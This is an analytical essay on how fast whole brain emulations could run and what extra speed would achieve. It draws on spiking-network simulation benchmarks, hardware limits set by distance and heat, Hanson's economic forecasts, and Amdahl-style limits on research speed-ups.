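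*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) shows the far end of the same curve, where adding processors slows the simulation. A small patch of cortex ran at 22.7 times real time on four chips, but at most 15.6 times on eight. Updating the simple neurons was the smallest part of the work, so the extra processors saved less time than the longer communication distances added. Five-compartment neurons need far more arithmetic, so a simulation of them should gain from more processors before it starts to slow. But a fast emulation would have to finish each step very quickly, which would make it more like the small patch than like CerebroSim.

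### Must the chips synchronise at every step?

Network delay alone doesn't rule out a speed-up of 100 on a machine spread over many nodes, even though each step would have to finish in 1 microsecond and a message takes about 1.07 microseconds to make one hop across LineShine's network. The delay would rule it out only if every chip needed the latest spikes from every other chip before starting its next step, and simulating a brain doesn't require that.

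Spikes take milliseconds to travel between areas of the visual cortex, but can take as little as 0.1 milliseconds within an area, according to Lober (2024), *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale multi-area model simulations*. If no spike from one group of chips can affect another group for at least a millisecond of brain time, each group can compute ten 0.1-millisecond steps before it needs data from the other. That millisecond lasts 200 microseconds of clock time at a speed-up of 5, and 10 microseconds at a speed-up of 100, which is still long enough for several network hops.

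The layout of neurons on the chips therefore matters a great deal. One chip's 4.3 million neurons would cover about 56 square millimetres of cortex, so most of the shortest connections could stay inside a single chip. Neurons near the edge of a patch would still have to exchange spikes with the neighbouring chip at nearly every step, over a fast local link. Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026) pursue the same idea for conventional supercomputers in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, and identify communication among all the nodes at once as the present bottleneck there.

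CerebroSim already exploits the delays, which average 76 steps in its model and range from 1 to 354. It sends the spikes that are due immediately, then uses spare network capacity to send later ones early. It also bundles spikes heading the same way, because the average message is only 357 bytes and network links work efficiently at several thousand. These changes improved the performance of the whole application by 59% to 262% compared with standard communication routines.

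A bolder method lets chips run ahead without waiting. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, synchronise only once every several steps. If a spike turns up late, the software rewinds the affected neuron to the moment the spike should have arrived, recalculates from there, and sends cancellations for any spikes the neuron shouldn't have fired. On a model of a marmoset's brain, this gave a useful but modest gain, running up to 1.4 times faster than the same simulator without it.

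Delays thus remove the objection about network hops, but they don't reduce the computation, because ten steps computed in one batch need as much arithmetic and memory traffic as ten computed separately. The 20,000-chip fleet would still run at one to five times human speed, and the delays would mainly help someone willing to pay for a much bigger fleet.

### What people have run so far

The largest simulations run far slower than the budget suggests. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a network of 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses on IBM's Blue Gene/Q supercomputer ran 388 times slower than real time. Its neurons were based on the design of an IBM chip, not on measurements of any brain. In *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* (2018), Jordan, Ippen and colleagues estimated that the biggest machines could simulate networks with realistic wiring only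 up to about 10% of the size of the human cortex.

The Fudan simulation, published in a journal in 2024, modeled 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) report in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* that one second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 and 119 seconds at 30. The usual figure of 1/120 of real time comes from the slowest of these runs. The running time less than doubled when the firing rate more than quadrupled, so most of the time went on work that did not depend on spikes.

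Even the 65-second case makes the method look closer to human speed than it is. The simulation advanced in steps of 1 millisecond, ten times coarser than the 0.1 milliseconds in the budget, and each step took 65 milliseconds of clock time. An emulation at human speed would have to finish each step in 0.1 milliseconds. Lu and colleagues also left out learning and the delays between neurons, and without delays the chips probably could not exchange signals in the background while they computed. Their chips had only 16 gigabytes of memory each, and better hardware and software should close much of the gap. Closing all of it would require making each step 650 times faster, for a model that also does far more work per neuron.

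CerebroSim, from September 2026, has the same 86 billion neurons but more synapses, 100 trillion, and it includes delays. Feng and colleagues report how well it scales but not its speed relative to real time, so it's unclear whether anyone has beaten Fudan's pace. It again uses the simple kind of neuron, and the team left out plasticity for lack of biological evidence.

One of CerebroSim's most effective ways to save memory would not work for emulating a person. Instead of storing synapses, it can generate them from a random seed whenever a spike needs them. Together with better indexing, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the baseline in a test on a small part of the brain. The method works because the wiring is drawn at random from brain-scan statistics, and the same seed always gives the same draw. No seed would reproduce the chemist's own synapses, so her emulation would have to store every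 one that mattered.

Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that a German team at the Jülich Research Centre has shown that a network with the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections would fit on JUPITER, a European supercomputer. In the same article, the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny cautions that researchers can build simulations as large as a brain but cannot simulate the brain itself.

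Adding biological detail takes far more computing power than adding neurons. In 2025 a team simulated the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation ran on 145,728 nodes, with about 62 neurons per node. A human brain at that ratio would need 1.4 billion nodes. If a faithful emulation requires such detail, the 20,000-chip estimate would not apply, and the first emulated person would run far below human speed or not at all.

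Simulations have clearly run faster than biology only for small circuits. The standard test is a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) traces its progress. When researchers introduced the model in 2014, one second of its activity took several minutes to compute. Specialised hardware ran it in real time in 2019. By 2023, a single graphics card ran it 3.7 times faster than real time, and a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips ran it 20 times faster.

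The record, from October 2026, is only slightly higher, at 22.7 times real time. Schöfmann and colleagues set it on chips made by the British company Graphcore, which keep their memory beside the processors. Each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time took 4.4 microseconds to compute. Researchers who build these models hope to reach 100 times real time, mainly to observe learning over simulated days.

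Chips this fast have limited capacity. At least four are needed to hold 300 million synapses. At that rate, a whole brain's 170 trillion synapses would take about 2.3 million chips, not counting the hardware needed to carry spikes from one side of the brain to the other.

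## How fast could emulations run on better hardware, and what would speed cost?

Better hardware could probably run an emulation hundreds or thousands of times faster than a living brain. Hanson argues that it could run a million times faster or more. That would violate no known law of physics, but the machine would have to be far smaller and more efficient than anything engineers can build today.

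### The argument for a million

Hanson compares signal speeds in brains and circuits in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*. Human nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. That is 1.25 million times faster than the fastest fibres and 300 million times faster than the slowest. An emulation on brain-sized hardware could therefore run at least a million times faster than the original brain if signal travel were the only constraint.

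Hanson then compares reaction times. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react to its inputs, while the fastest transistors he cites switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, over ten billion times faster. Emulating a neuron takes many switches, so he supposes that a parallel program could compute one firing in 15 nanoseconds, or 10,000 of these cycles. That is about 1.3 million times faster than the neuron.

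The arithmetic is right, and 10,000 cycles is a reasonable allowance for 20 milliseconds of brain time. That time contains 200 steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so each step gets 50 cycles. A neuron model with five compartments needs about 345 operations per step, and a dedicated circuit could do many of them at the same time.

The weak point in Hanson's estimate is the length of the cycle. The 1.5 trillionths of a second is the switching time of a single, exceptionally fast transistor, but a processor's clock cycle must allow time for a long chain of transistors to switch one after another. The Graphcore chips that Schöfmann and colleagues used for their record simulation run at 1.85 gigahertz, so each cycle lasts about 540 trillionths of a second, 360 times as long as Hanson's. With 10,000 cycles of that length, the speed-up falls from 1.3 million to about 3,700. At a million times human speed,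 a whole time step would have to fit into a fifth of one cycle.

Existing software is much less efficient than Hanson's example. The record simulation spends about 8,100 cycles on each time step, 160 times as many as his example allows, although each processor thread has only 2.7 synapses to update per step on average. Threads spend some of the remaining cycles waiting, because spikes land unevenly. The busiest thread has at least five times the average load, and the others can't move on until it finishes. Hardware designed for brains could remove much of this waste, but its clock rate would still limit its speed.

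### The limit set by distance

Even infinitely fast processors would have to wait for signals from each other. Suppose a spike takes a time t to travel between two areas of a living brain. An emulation with a speed-up of S has only t/S of clock time to deliver that spike. If the hardware for the two areas is a distance L apart and signals travel at speed v, delivery takes at least L/v. The speed-up therefore can't exceed the brain's own delay divided by the machine's:

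S ≤ t ÷ (L/v)

A fibre that carries signals at 120 metres per second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.25 milliseconds. At half the speed of light, a signal crosses a 100-metre-wide machine in 667 nanoseconds, which limits the speed-up to about 1,900 times. It crosses a head-sized machine in 1 nanosecond, which raises the limit to 1.25 million times, Hanson's figure again. These limits are strict because they assume the fastest fibres. Most connections inside the brain are much slower, and one with a 10-millisecond delay would allow a speed-up of 15,000 times even in the 100-metre machine.

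The calculation also overestimates the maximum speedup because a faster emulation needs more processors, which take up space. If the machine is a cube whose volume grows in proportion to speed, its width grows with the cube root of S. Substituting this into the inequality gives S ≤ (t × v/L₁)^(3/4), where L₁ is the width of the machine that runs the brain at human speed.

| Width of the machine | Time for a signal to cross it | Highest speed-up if the width stays fixed | Highest speed-up if L₁ is this width and the machine grows with speed |
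|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 667 nanoseconds | 1,900 | 290 |
| 10 metres | 67 nanoseconds | 19,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 metre | 6.7 nanoseconds | 190,000 | 9,000 |
| 15 centimetres | 1 nanosecond | 1.25 million | 37,000 |

By the formula in the last column, a million-fold speed-up needs hardware compact enough to run the brain at human speed in a cube less than 2 millimetres wide. The formula is somewhat too pessimistic, because the processors have to increase in number with speed but the memory doesn't. Even so, Hanson's million-fold speed-up depends on shrinking the whole machine as well as on faster circuits.

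### Hardware that already runs 1,000 times faster than biology

BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, runs model neurons about 1,000 times faster than living ones. Each neuron is a small analogue circuit in which a capacitor stores charge much as a cell membrane does, so the voltage changes continuously and the chip doesn't calculate it step by step. *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes the circuit with two equations, one for the voltage and one for a slower current that adapts to the neuron's recent activity. The circuit's capacitance and conductance determine how quickly the voltage changes, and the designers chose values that produce the speedup.

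Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, connected several of these chips and found that a spike takes 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to get from one to another, or about a millisecond of brain time at a speed-up of 1,000. That delay is roughly a tenth of the time over which a neuron's voltage typically fades, so many networks should tolerate it. For networks that don't, operators can lower the speed-up within the hardware's range.

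Nearly all of this delay comes from the electronics that pack, route and unpack the spikes. Each link is at most 37.5 centimetres long, so a signal travelling at half the speed of light would cross two of them in 5 nanoseconds. Even if all the hardware fitted in one room, a delay of 1.3 microseconds would cap a whole-brain emulation at about 960 times human speed if signals on its fastest long-range connections had to arrive on time.

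The bigger problem is size, because a chip has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapse circuits and can't reuse these circuits to simulate different neurons in turn, as an ordinary processor can. At one circuit per synapse, a human brain's 170 trillion synapses would need 1.3 billion chips. Ilmberger and Schemmel's design can extend to at least 120 chips with 15 million synapses, about a twentieth of the number under one square millimetre of cortex. An earlier, wafer-sized version of the hardware ran a model of that patch 10,000 times faster than biology, but Senk and colleagues report that the model was scaled down.

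Special-purpose chips also restrict the model. Schöfmann and colleagues point out that the Loihi and TrueNorth chips limit the precision of synapse strengths, the range of delays and the ways neurons can behave. Emulating the chemist on such chips would mean assuming that the details of her brain lost to these limits don't matter.

### What an extra unit of speed costs

Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed the "top cheap" speed. Below it, an hour of subjective time costs about the same at any speed, because operators can spread the neurons over more processors and rent each processor for less time.

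If cost is exactly proportional to speed, running the chemist at 1,000 times human speed takes 20 million chips and $40 million an hour. A subjective year of her work still costs about $350 million, but it takes about nine hours instead of a calendar year. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggested that cost stays proportional to speed up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, he suggested, a 1% increase in speed adds more than 1% to the cost, and this premium becomes infinite at perhaps a billion times human speed.

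One objection is that computers don't speed up this smoothly. Raising a processor's clock speed increases the energy that each operation uses, so a processor that ran 1,000 times faster would cost far more than 1,000 times as much to run. Adding processors avoids that problem but creates overhead. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to digital minds, the speed-up is 1/((1 − f) + f/n) if a fraction f of the work can run in parallel on n processors. When 0.1% of the work has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than 1,000 times faster. Brain simulations have something like a sequential part because every chip has to wait for spikes from other chips.

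The point about clock speed matters little within Hanson's proportional range, where operators can speed up an emulation by spreading its neurons over more processors instead of raising the clock speed. It applies once each processor simulates a single neuron, because the neurons can't be spread any further.

The point about overhead is stronger, and measurements support it. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021), simulating a square millimetre of cortex on two computing nodes instead of one raised the energy per synaptic event (one spike reaching one synapse) from 0.33 to 0.48 microjoules. The second node made the simulation only about 1.3 times faster, according to figures compiled by Senk and colleagues. Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation slowed down when they spread it over eight chips, with about 9,600 neurons on each. A whole brain on the chemist's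 hardware would have that few neurons per chip at a speed-up of about 450. Simulations of her more detailed neurons should scale somewhat further, so on chips like today's the proportional range probably ends in the hundreds or low thousands.

Speeding up an emulation makes it harder to deliver spikes on time and share the work evenly among chips, but the volume of data is less of a problem. At one spike per neuron per second, each of the chemist's 20,000 chips handles about 8.5 billion synaptic events a second. That number stays the same at 1,000 times human speed, because each chip then has a thousandth as many synapses, each receiving spikes 1,000 times as often. A chip never needs to receive more spikes than it has events to process, so at 8 bytes per spike its incoming traffic can't exceed about 70 gigabytes a second.

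### Why Hanson expects about 1,000 times human speed

Hanson thinks a million times human speed is affordable, but he expects most emulations to run far slower, mostly for social reasons. In *Variations*, another chapter of the book, he puts the first ones near human speed and most later ones within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed.

The upper limit on speed comes from the need to meet others. Two people can talk comfortably in virtual reality if the signal delay between them is shorter than their reaction time. If a human reacts in a tenth of a second, an emulation running 1,000 times faster reacts in 100 microseconds, during which a signal at half the speed of light travels 15 kilometres. These emulations can therefore meet anyone in a fair-sized city without moving their hardware. At a million times human speed, the distance shrinks to 15 metres, and everyone who wants to work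 together has to compete for the same expensive space.

Career length sets the lower limit on speed. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks, and thinks anyone running much slower than 1,000 times human speed would see their job change before their career ended. A 40-year career would take about 15 days of clock time at 1,000 times human speed, but nearly five months at 100 times.

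Hanson's figure of 1,000 times human speed is an economic forecast that depends on how fast the economy grows. If the economy doubled every few years, a career at ten times human speed would end before the work had changed much, so there would be less reason to pay for more speed. Hanson also thinks typical speeds might slowly decline as cities spread out and signals take longer to cross them.

### Energy and heat

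Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 nanojoules per synaptic event, among the lowest figures for any simulation of this kind. A human brain with 170 trillion synapses and one spike per neuron per second has 170 trillion such events a second. At that efficiency, emulating it at human speed would take about 2.2 megawatts, even with very simple neurons, while a living brain uses about 20 watts. At 1,000 times human speed the emulation would need 2.2 gigawatts, the output of about two large nuclear reactors, and at a million times it would need 2.2 terawatts.

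Newer hardware has been both faster and more energy-efficient. In Senk and colleagues' figures, the energy per synaptic event fell from almost 10 microjoules in a 2018 simulation to 0.048 microjoules in a 2023 one, and speed improved about as much.

Keith Henson, a futurist quoted at length in Overcoming Bias' *Henson On Ems*, has described how emulations might run a million times faster than a brain. Each emulated person would be a 10-centimetre cube in the deep ocean, drawing 20 kilowatts and cooled by a litre of water per second, which would warm by about 5 °C. The cooling arithmetic is correct, but 20 kilowatts is only 1,000 times a brain's power, so the hardware would have to be 1,000 times as energy-efficient as a brain. At the brain's own efficiency, each cube would draw 20 megawatts and need a tonne of water every second. Robin Hanson objected that running a million times faster should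 cost a million times as much, which most emulations might not be able to afford.

The physical minimum is far lower than any of these figures. Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules as heat. American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards* gives the example of a computer with a trillion transistors, each switching a trillion times a second, which would lose about 3 kilowatts this way. The 13 nanojoules that today's best simulation uses per synaptic event could erase more than 4 trillion bits at this limit. If an emulation needed 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second of brain time and erased 1,000 bits in each, it would use at least about 1 watt at human speed and 1 megawatt at a million times human speed. The limit matters only for very fast emulations or very efficient hardware.

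Reversible computing could use less energy per operation than Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, so it rarely has to erase anything, but its gates must change state gradually. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, expected ordinary gates to reach Landauer's limit around 2035, after which running a reversible gate half as fast would erase half as many bits per operation.

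He then worked out the cheapest speed for such gates. Suppose N processors each run at speed s, so that they do N × s operations per second. The hardware costs p per processor. Energy and cooling cost q × s² per processor, because faster gates do more operations and lose more energy in each one. The cost per operation is then

p/s + q × s

This is lowest when p = q × s², so half of the budget goes to hardware and half to energy and cooling.

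Once an emulation has run out of parallelism, its gates have to run faster to speed it up further, and this quickly gets expensive. By the same formula, running them at k times the cheapest speed multiplies the cost per operation by (k + 1/k)/2. Doubling the cheapest speed adds only 25% to that cost, but running the gates at ten times the cheapest speed makes each operation about five times as expensive. The emulation also performs ten times as many operations per hour, so it costs about 50 times as much per hour.

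Removing the heat also takes space. Hanson expects pipes of cooling fluid to fill about half the volume of a city packed with computers. He doesn't think this limits the size of cities, because the share of space needed for branching pipes rises by only the same small amount each time the city's volume doubles. If pipes filled half of a single emulation's machine, they would make it about 26% wider, which would lower the speed limit set by signal distance by about a fifth. Short bursts of speed might be cheaper, since the hardware can absorb some heat and cool down later.

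### Running a smaller model

Distillation can speed up a network without faster hardware. AI developers use it to train a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. They run the teacher on many inputs, record its outputs and adjust the student's connections until its outputs match the teacher's. According to *inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, developers often distil large sparse models, which use only part of the network for each input, into dense ones after training.

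Nobody has tried this on an emulation, because there isn't one to use as a teacher, but it could greatly reduce the hardware needed. A student with 10 trillion connections stored in one byte each would fit in the memory of 125 chips, instead of the 20,000 needed for the full emulation. The smaller machine would also loosen the distance limit.

It is harder to decide what the student should imitate. If it learned only from the chemist's words and actions, it would be a simulation of her rather than an emulation. Trainers could also record the emulation's internal signals, which contain far more information. To capture how she learns, they would need to record long stretches of her subjective time. At $350 million per subjective year, 1,000 years of recordings would cost $350 billion.

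Distilling one part at a time would be safer. Trainers could replace the detailed neuron model with a small network that gives nearly the same output for the same input. If that cut the arithmetic per neuron to a tenth, the whole emulation would need about a seventh as much computation, but the same amount of memory for its synapses. Operators could then test the small network in a copy of the chemist.

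Better algorithms can add more speed than better chips. Sotala cites a production planning benchmark that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000. But anyone can check the answer to a planning problem, and it would take much longer to judge whether a distilled emulation of a chemist is still as good a chemist and still the same person.

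### Very slow emulations

Running an emulation more slowly saves money only while processing is the main cost, because storing its synapses takes the same amount of computer memory at any speed. According to AI Impacts, Hanson used this to estimate the slowest speed worth running, which is roughly where processing and memory cost the same. His estimates range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed, with a middle figure of a ten-billionth. An emulation running at that middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

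More recent estimates of what an emulation needs imply a much higher minimum speed, below which slowing it down saves little money. If the emulation is held in the memory of AI chips, that minimum is already close to human speed, because memory determines how many chips it needs. Storing it on hard disks is far cheaper. An emulation with plasticity takes about 5.4 petabytes, which would cost roughly $80,000 at $15 per terabyte, or $16,000 a year if the disks last five years. Renting one AI chip for a year costs about the same, and one chip could do the arithmetic for the chemist at about a five-thousandth of human speed. Slowing her down further would save little, because the disks would cost the same.

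Disks couldn't keep up even with that. If 270 disks each held 20 terabytes and transferred 250 megabytes a second, reading and rewriting all her synapses once would take almost two days. At one spike per neuron per second, that would simulate about one second of her life.

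## What would a faster mind achieve, and where do the returns diminish?

A faster emulation finishes its thinking sooner, but most work also involves waiting for experiments, machines or other people. This waiting limits what speed can achieve, and for many kinds of research the limit is low.

The strongest claims about fast minds leave out the time that physical work takes. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He imagines an emulation at 10,000 times human speed writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four years of work would take about three and a half hours at that speed, but only if the thesis required nothing but thinking. A chemist would also have to run reactions, which take the same time however fast the chemist thinks.

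### The speed explosion

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed that fast minds could make themselves faster still. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) calls this the "speed explosion". Suppose human-level AIs design computer chips, and doubling the chips' speed takes them two subjective years. The first doubling takes two calendar years. If the AIs move to the new chips after each doubling, the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this version of the argument in a 1996 essay that he has since marked obsolete.

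Emulated engineers could start the same loop. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would eventually stop it, but he thinks speed might still far exceed human capacity in a relatively short time.

The four-year figure assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each takes one and a half times as much as the last, the doubling times still add up to a finite total, but it is eight years. If each takes more than twice as much as the last, every doubling takes longer than the one before and there is no explosion. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-larger research effort, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. So the thought needed per doubling probably rises, and the dispute is about how fast.

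The series also leaves out the time needed to build the computers, which Sotala names as one thing that could stop the loop. If manufacturing each generation takes six months, however fast the designers work, ten doublings take nine years instead of just under four. After that, speed doubles about every six months. That is still very fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth, and it would soon reach the limits that distance and heat set on the hardware.

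### When only part of the work speeds up

Suppose a share p of a project's time is thinking and the rest is waiting. If the thinker speeds up by a factor S and the waiting stays the same, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/S)

Amdahl's law applies to projects as well as computer programs. Suppose an emulated chemist has a project that would take 100 days at human speed, 90 of them thinking and 10 waiting for reactions, so p, the share that can be sped up, is 0.9. At ten times human speed, the thinking takes 9 days and the project takes 19, which is 5.3 times faster. At 1,000 times human speed, the thinking takes about two hours and the project takes just over 10 days, which is 9.9 times faster. Because the reactions still take 10 days, faster thinking can't make the project more than 10 times faster.

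Most of the gain comes early. Thinking and waiting take equal time when S = p/(1 − p), which is 9 for this project, and the project then runs at half its maximum pace. At higher speeds, the chemist spends more time waiting than thinking. If her operators kept her running at 1,000 times human speed during the 10 days of reactions, she would experience them as 27 years.

The table applies the formula to four kinds of work. The thinking shares are rough guesses to illustrate the range, and nobody has measured them.

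| Work | What it waits for | Thinking share | Speed-up at S = 10 | At S = 100 | At S = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Other people's checks | 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Software | Test runs, reviews, users | 0.95 | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| Chip design | Simulations, test chips from the factory | 0.75 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Drug development | Animal studies, clinical trials | 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

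*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* works through similar cases with a device from the anime series Dragon Ball Z, a sealed room in which a year passes during one day outside. Programmers could come out the next day with a year's worth of new code, but someone would still have to test it in real conditions, review it and send it to customers. Medical researchers could read many papers there but couldn't run a trial. Even pooling the results of published trials would often stall, because the papers leave out numbers that only their authors can supply.

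Computers also don't speed up when the programmer does, so the faster an emulation thinks, the longer its programs seem to take. At 1,000 times human speed, a 10-second test takes nearly three subjective hours. Hanson therefore expects emulations to favour software that can run on many processors at once and largely give up on programs that have to run one step after another.

The formula can be too optimistic because it assumes that thinking and waiting alternate, when in practice they overlap. A chemist may have 90 days of thinking to do on a project while 60 days of experiments run in the background, so she hardly notices the wait. However fast she thought, the project would still take at least 60 days, making it at most 1.5 times faster. The delays researchers complain about today are therefore a poor guide to the delays that faster researchers would face.

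The ceiling applies only to the speed of each project, so a faster chemist can still run more projects at once. While one reaction runs, she can think about ten others, as long as there are enough laboratories. At 100 times human speed, she could keep about eleven 100-day projects going at once and finish more than a hundred in 100 days. Speed therefore helps a good deal with many independent projects, but much less when each project depends on the result of the last, because the waits then add up.

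### Can thought replace experiments?

A fast thinker could also plan better experiments and so need fewer. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The formula for partial speed-up is the special case σ = 0.5.

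Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research, where the experiments run on computers. They model progress as

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms so far, and φ describes whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as A rises. F combines research computing K with thinking labour L in a way governed by σ. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for parallel researchers getting in each other's way. θ is a constant.

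Whitfill and Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to measure how each firm's computing per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. The firms bought much more computing per person, which gave σ = 2.58, meaning that thought and computing replace each other easily. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the firm's biggest model. Those models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and σ came out at −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

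These estimates imply very different gains for a fast mind. If thinking has a weight of 0.9, as in the chemist's project, and is sped up 1,000 times, effective research effort rises about 840-fold with σ = 2.58 and 10-fold with σ = 0.5. With σ = 0 it doesn't rise at all, because the laboratory was already running at full capacity. The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. They consist of 27 observations from four firms, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm always spent a third as much computing on research as on training.

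Chemistry is probably nearer the low end. A chemist can often avoid a badly chosen experiment by thinking it through, but eventually she has to test whether the compound works.

### One fast mind or a hundred copies?

With the same computing budget, the chemist's operators could run her at 100 times human speed or run 100 copies of her at human speed. Hardware aside, the better choice depends on the structure of the problem.

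Suppose a proof needs 50 steps, each of which takes a week at normal speed and can't begin until the previous one is finished. The fast mind completes it in three and a half days. The hundred copies need most of the 50 weeks, although they can try a hundred ideas at each step and keep the best. Long proofs and the design of large, coherent programs both have this sequential structure. Hanson suggests that a very fast emulation, or a small team of them, might spend a whole subjective lifetime building a single software system.

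Searches are different because copies can divide the work. If there are 100 promising catalysts to assess, the fast mind takes them one at a time, the copies take one each, and both finish together, provided somebody assigns the catalysts. If each copy instead picks one at random without telling the others, they will cover only about 63 of the 100. Copies of one chemist would probably do worse than random, because they have the same training and taste and would tend to pick the same catalysts.

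Based on the cases where it has been measured, Hanson believes that research progress rises with roughly the square root of the number of researchers. A hundred copies would then make ten times the progress of one. A single mind at 100 times human speed doesn't duplicate its own work, so it could do better than that wherever thinking is the bottleneck. But it can also spend a subjective decade on a wrong approach in five weeks, so copies do better when the work needs independent checking, particularly if they are copies of different people.

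Teams that mix fast and human-speed minds may do better than either arrangement. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast, because a fast mind can coordinate more tasks. A manager at 100 times human speed has 800 subjective hours in an eight-hour day, enough to give each of 100 human-speed workers eight hours of attention. She would have to communicate in writing, because a ten-minute conversation at a worker's speed would take almost 17 hours of her subjective time.

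Speed is most valuable in competition. Sotala notes that a mind running only 10% faster than an equally able rival gains more than a month every year. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* gives the example of a hedge fund whose analysts get a year to study the market before anyone else can react. The fund might pay millions for that, though the world would learn very little.

### Speed without better ideas

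In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Most people would say no. Chalmers similarly treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that is only faster doesn't count as more intelligent.

There is good reason to think that a fast human mind would keep making progress. A person can write down an intermediate result and use it a year later, learn a new branch of mathematics, and build a tool for a job too big to hold in mind. A dog can do almost none of this, so its thousandth year would be much like its first. Scientific teams also solve problems over decades that none of their members could have solved in an afternoon.

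Even with notes, some insights may require holding more ideas in mind at once than the chemist can manage, and running faster doesn't expand her working memory. She would also bring the same habits to every attempt. Fields often advance when someone arrives with a different way of looking at them, so a thousand subjective years of one chemist would not be equivalent to the careers of 25 chemists in succession. Speed probably gets an emulation to the answers that a capable person could reach eventually, but nobody knows how many of the important answers those include.

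### Would fast researchers speed up growth?

In his summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that emulations' ability to run faster than humans "should not much increase growth", and he lists the opposite view among the myths about economic growth. He does expect an economy of emulations to grow very fast, but mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines.

He argues that if cost is proportional to speed, a researcher at 1,000 times human speed costs as much as 1,000 researchers at human speed, so the economy gets no more thinking for its money. He also argues that most innovation comes from people doing their ordinary jobs, and that research in one area depends on advances in others. If more research were enough to produce rapid growth, countries that spend heavily on it should grow much faster than the rest, and he sees little sign of that.

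The square-root rule is the part of the argument most open to challenge. If progress grows more slowly than the number of researchers because they duplicate each other's work (λ in Whitfill and Wu's equation), then speed avoids the problem. Under the rule, a thousand human-speed copies would make about 32 times the progress of one, while one researcher at 1,000 times human speed might, on a purely theoretical problem, make close to 1,000 times. If progress lags because good ideas get harder to find (φ in the equation), or because they come from factory floors and hospital wards, a fast researcher faces the same shortage of ideas as everyone else.

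Hanson's mistaken forecast about AI built from scratch also weakens his argument here, because it rested on the same picture of slow, scattered innovation. AI's progress since then shows that one field can advance much faster than the economy around it. That progress relied on fast-growing computing power as well as on researchers, so it doesn't prove that thinking alone can drive a field. Fast emulations would most likely also produce uneven progress, with quick advances in mathematics and software and a much smaller effect on anything that has to be built, grown or tested on patients.

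### Rigidity, isolation and fresh data

Emulations may become less capable with experience, even without bodily aging. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems, become inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, and he expects emulations to become uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries. At 1,000 times human speed, three centuries pass in about 110 days. At that rate, a year-long project would need several emulated chemists in succession.

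The evidence for this is thin. Nobody has lived for 150 years, and it is hard to tell how much older scientists slow down because of long experience and how much because of ageing tissue, which an emulation wouldn't have. Rigidity may also be easy to work around at high speed. The operators could start a fresh copy from a scan of the chemist at her best and give it five subjective years to study its predecessor's notes, which would take less than two days. Anything the predecessor knew but couldn't write down would be lost. Sotala mentions a smaller version of this, drawn from Carl Shulman's work, in which operators replace a tired emulation with a saved copy that is rested and motivated.

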